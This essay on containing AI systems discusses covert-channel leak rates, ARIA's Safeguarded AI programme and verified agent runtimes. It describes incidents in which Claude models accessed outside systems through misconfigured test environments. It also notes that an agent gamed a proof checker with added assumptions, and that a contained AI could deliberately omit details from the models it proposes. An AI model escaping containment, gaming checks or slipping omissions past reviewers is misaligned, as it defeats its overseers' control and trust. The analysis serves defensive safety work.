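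Operators can also accept some leakage and limit its rate, as Lampson suggested in 1973. Suppose an AI model's parameters take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 100 bits a second, which the Orange Book classed as a high rate, leaking them would take about 2,500 years, while leaking a 128-bit key would take just over a second. A rate limit can protect a large model from theft, but it cannot stop a short message from getting out. The limit also has to apply to the combined rate of all channels, and operators cannot count channels that nobody has discovered.

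### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple later tested these ideas as the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs against a mathematical model. ARIA hoped this demonstration would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind such a gatekeeper.

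The programme has since dropped that goal. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, which made it less worthwhile to train specialised AI systems for the programme's tools. The new director, Nora Ammann, who co-authored the 2024 paper, adds in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. The programme moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for modelling and verification, and now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to its current web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million, and their aims include containing AI agents.

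The case for this shift rests partly on an earlier success in HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Attackers tried for a long time to break into vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, that used verified components such as seL4. Ammann reports that the components withstood the attacks.

ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), limits its claim for this approach to what it calls "pure cyber", attacks that consist of sending bits through wires. For these attacks, it claims that if engineers can specify a system's possible behaviours and prove that the system stays within them, "there is nothing left for the attacker to find". A footnote excludes misconfiguration, manipulation of people, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

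The rest of the document is more cautious, warning that a specification may be incomplete, that a threat model may omit real attacks, and that assumptions may fail in use. ARIA therefore planned a red team, independent of the builders, to attack each system. In each eight-week cycle, the builders have six weeks to write and verify a component, the red team has one week to break it, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results. Attacks on the real system can reveal errors in the assumptions as well as in the code, though one week leaves little time to discover a hardware effect.

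One of the call's example projects is a verified runtime for AI agents. Its design does not rely on the agent behaving well, because an attacker may take control of it. Each agent runs in its own compartment and can use only the tools, files and network addresses for which it holds an unforgeable token, called a capability. For example, an agent with tokens for one folder and one web address cannot open a second folder, and any program it starts gets only the authority the agent passes on. ARIA names seL4, which already controls access this way, as a possible basis.

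A proof of this design would support the integrity claim and part of the confidentiality claim. The outlined specification covers what an agent has authority to use, but not how long operations take or how much memory an agent consumes, so timing channels and resource exhaustion would need further work. It also doesn't cover whether an agent has been given the right tokens. If an administrator gives an agent a token for the wrong address, the runtime will let the agent connect, and doing so will comply with the specification.

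### Test environments that were connected to the internet

Misconfiguration has already caused one form of AI containment to fail. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions for each test, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open in the test environments, which an outside company had built.

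Nobody had claimed a proof of isolation for these environments. A proof that a model in them could not affect outside systems would almost certainly have assumed that there was no route to the internet. Because there was one, the proof would still have been valid but would have guaranteed nothing. Even a perfect kernel would not have helped, because the configuration allowed the connection.

The assumption was also hard to check afterwards. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. In August it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look, and found no others as serious. Testing the assumption beforehand would have been much easier. Before each run, an operator can try to open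 outside connections from within the environment. If one succeeds, the isolation has failed, but even if none does, there may be a route the operator did not try.

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is a good argument for containment, and it suggests that ordinary isolation would have been enough here, without any proof about caches or timing. Anthropic also says secure infrastructure is only one of several necessary layers, because its models had misread or disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet.

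A fifth incident did not involve a false assumption of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions online. Isolation could not have prevented this, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Proofs written by AI

AI has removed much of the labour that used to limit formal verification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the AI system can try again. So people don't have to trust the AI system that wrote the proof. Progress was still uneven at about that time. In a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, language models produced verified programs from given specifications in 82% of tasks in the language Dafny,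 but in only 27% in Lean. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when the coding agent Claude Code was new, reports that it could complete many complex proof steps but needed a person as its "project manager".

A year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the verification company Theorem. In some cases it first had to fix bugs, including some that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

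The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with fuzzers. To fuzz a library, engineers write a small test program that passes each input to some of the library's functions. A fuzzer can try millions of inputs, but a proof covers every input up to the size limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 such programs, with about 750,000 lines of proof per program. The proofs show that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

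These guarantees have clear limits:

- The input must be smaller than 64 MB.
- The test program runs in a single thread.
- The code is compiled for RISC-V processors, and the proofs use a model of the processor and of Linux.
- A program that calls other functions of the library, or calls the same ones differently, is not covered.

Within these limits, the result is valuable for containment. Attackers often take over programs through memory errors, so removing these errors from the libraries a container relies on makes the container stronger. But the property does not restrict how long a program takes or what its timing reveals, and a program that never crashes can still produce wrong results. Anyone relying on such a proof should also check what the modelled Linux does when memory runs out, since real Linux may kill a program after granting the memory.

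Trusting the checker is also less simple than Kleppmann's argument suggests. An AI agent can satisfy a checker by adding an assumption or excluding code from verification, as Philipp's agent did. ARIA also warns that AI systems searching for proofs will tend to exploit any flaw in the checker itself, because a false proof that the checker accepts counts as a success in the search. One of ARIA's example projects is therefore a proof-checking kernel with its own proof of soundness.

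### Deciding what to model

Writing proofs about an operating-system kernel is quite different work from deciding what to model. Researchers have tried language models on kernel proofs since at least 2024, when the benchmark Selene turned lemmas from seL4 into test problems. AI could probably help more with maintaining existing proofs. The first plan for time protection broke hundreds of proofs, which would have been laborious to repair. A checker can confirm each repair, so such work is well suited to AI.

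The seL4 team avoided most of these repairs by changing the model instead. A proof checker cannot verify that a changed model still represents the real kernel. Only measurements showed the leak that the team blamed on the Intel prefetcher, and no proof could have revealed it.

Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and the programme funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and missing cases. ARIA also wants its teams to choose the right threat model and proof boundary and to make precise claims. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help by criticising specifications and finding cases where two versions differ. An AI agent could also run timing measurements on real processors.

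A proof checker can verify proofs about a model that an AI system proposes, but it can't verify that the model matches the hardware. If the system proposes a processor model with no prefetcher, every proof about that model can be valid even if the real processor has one, so someone still has to check the processor. This is a particular problem when the proposal comes from the system being contained, or from a similar one, because an omission could be deliberate. People might find such an omission if they have a short list of the model's assumptions that they can read and test against the hardware.
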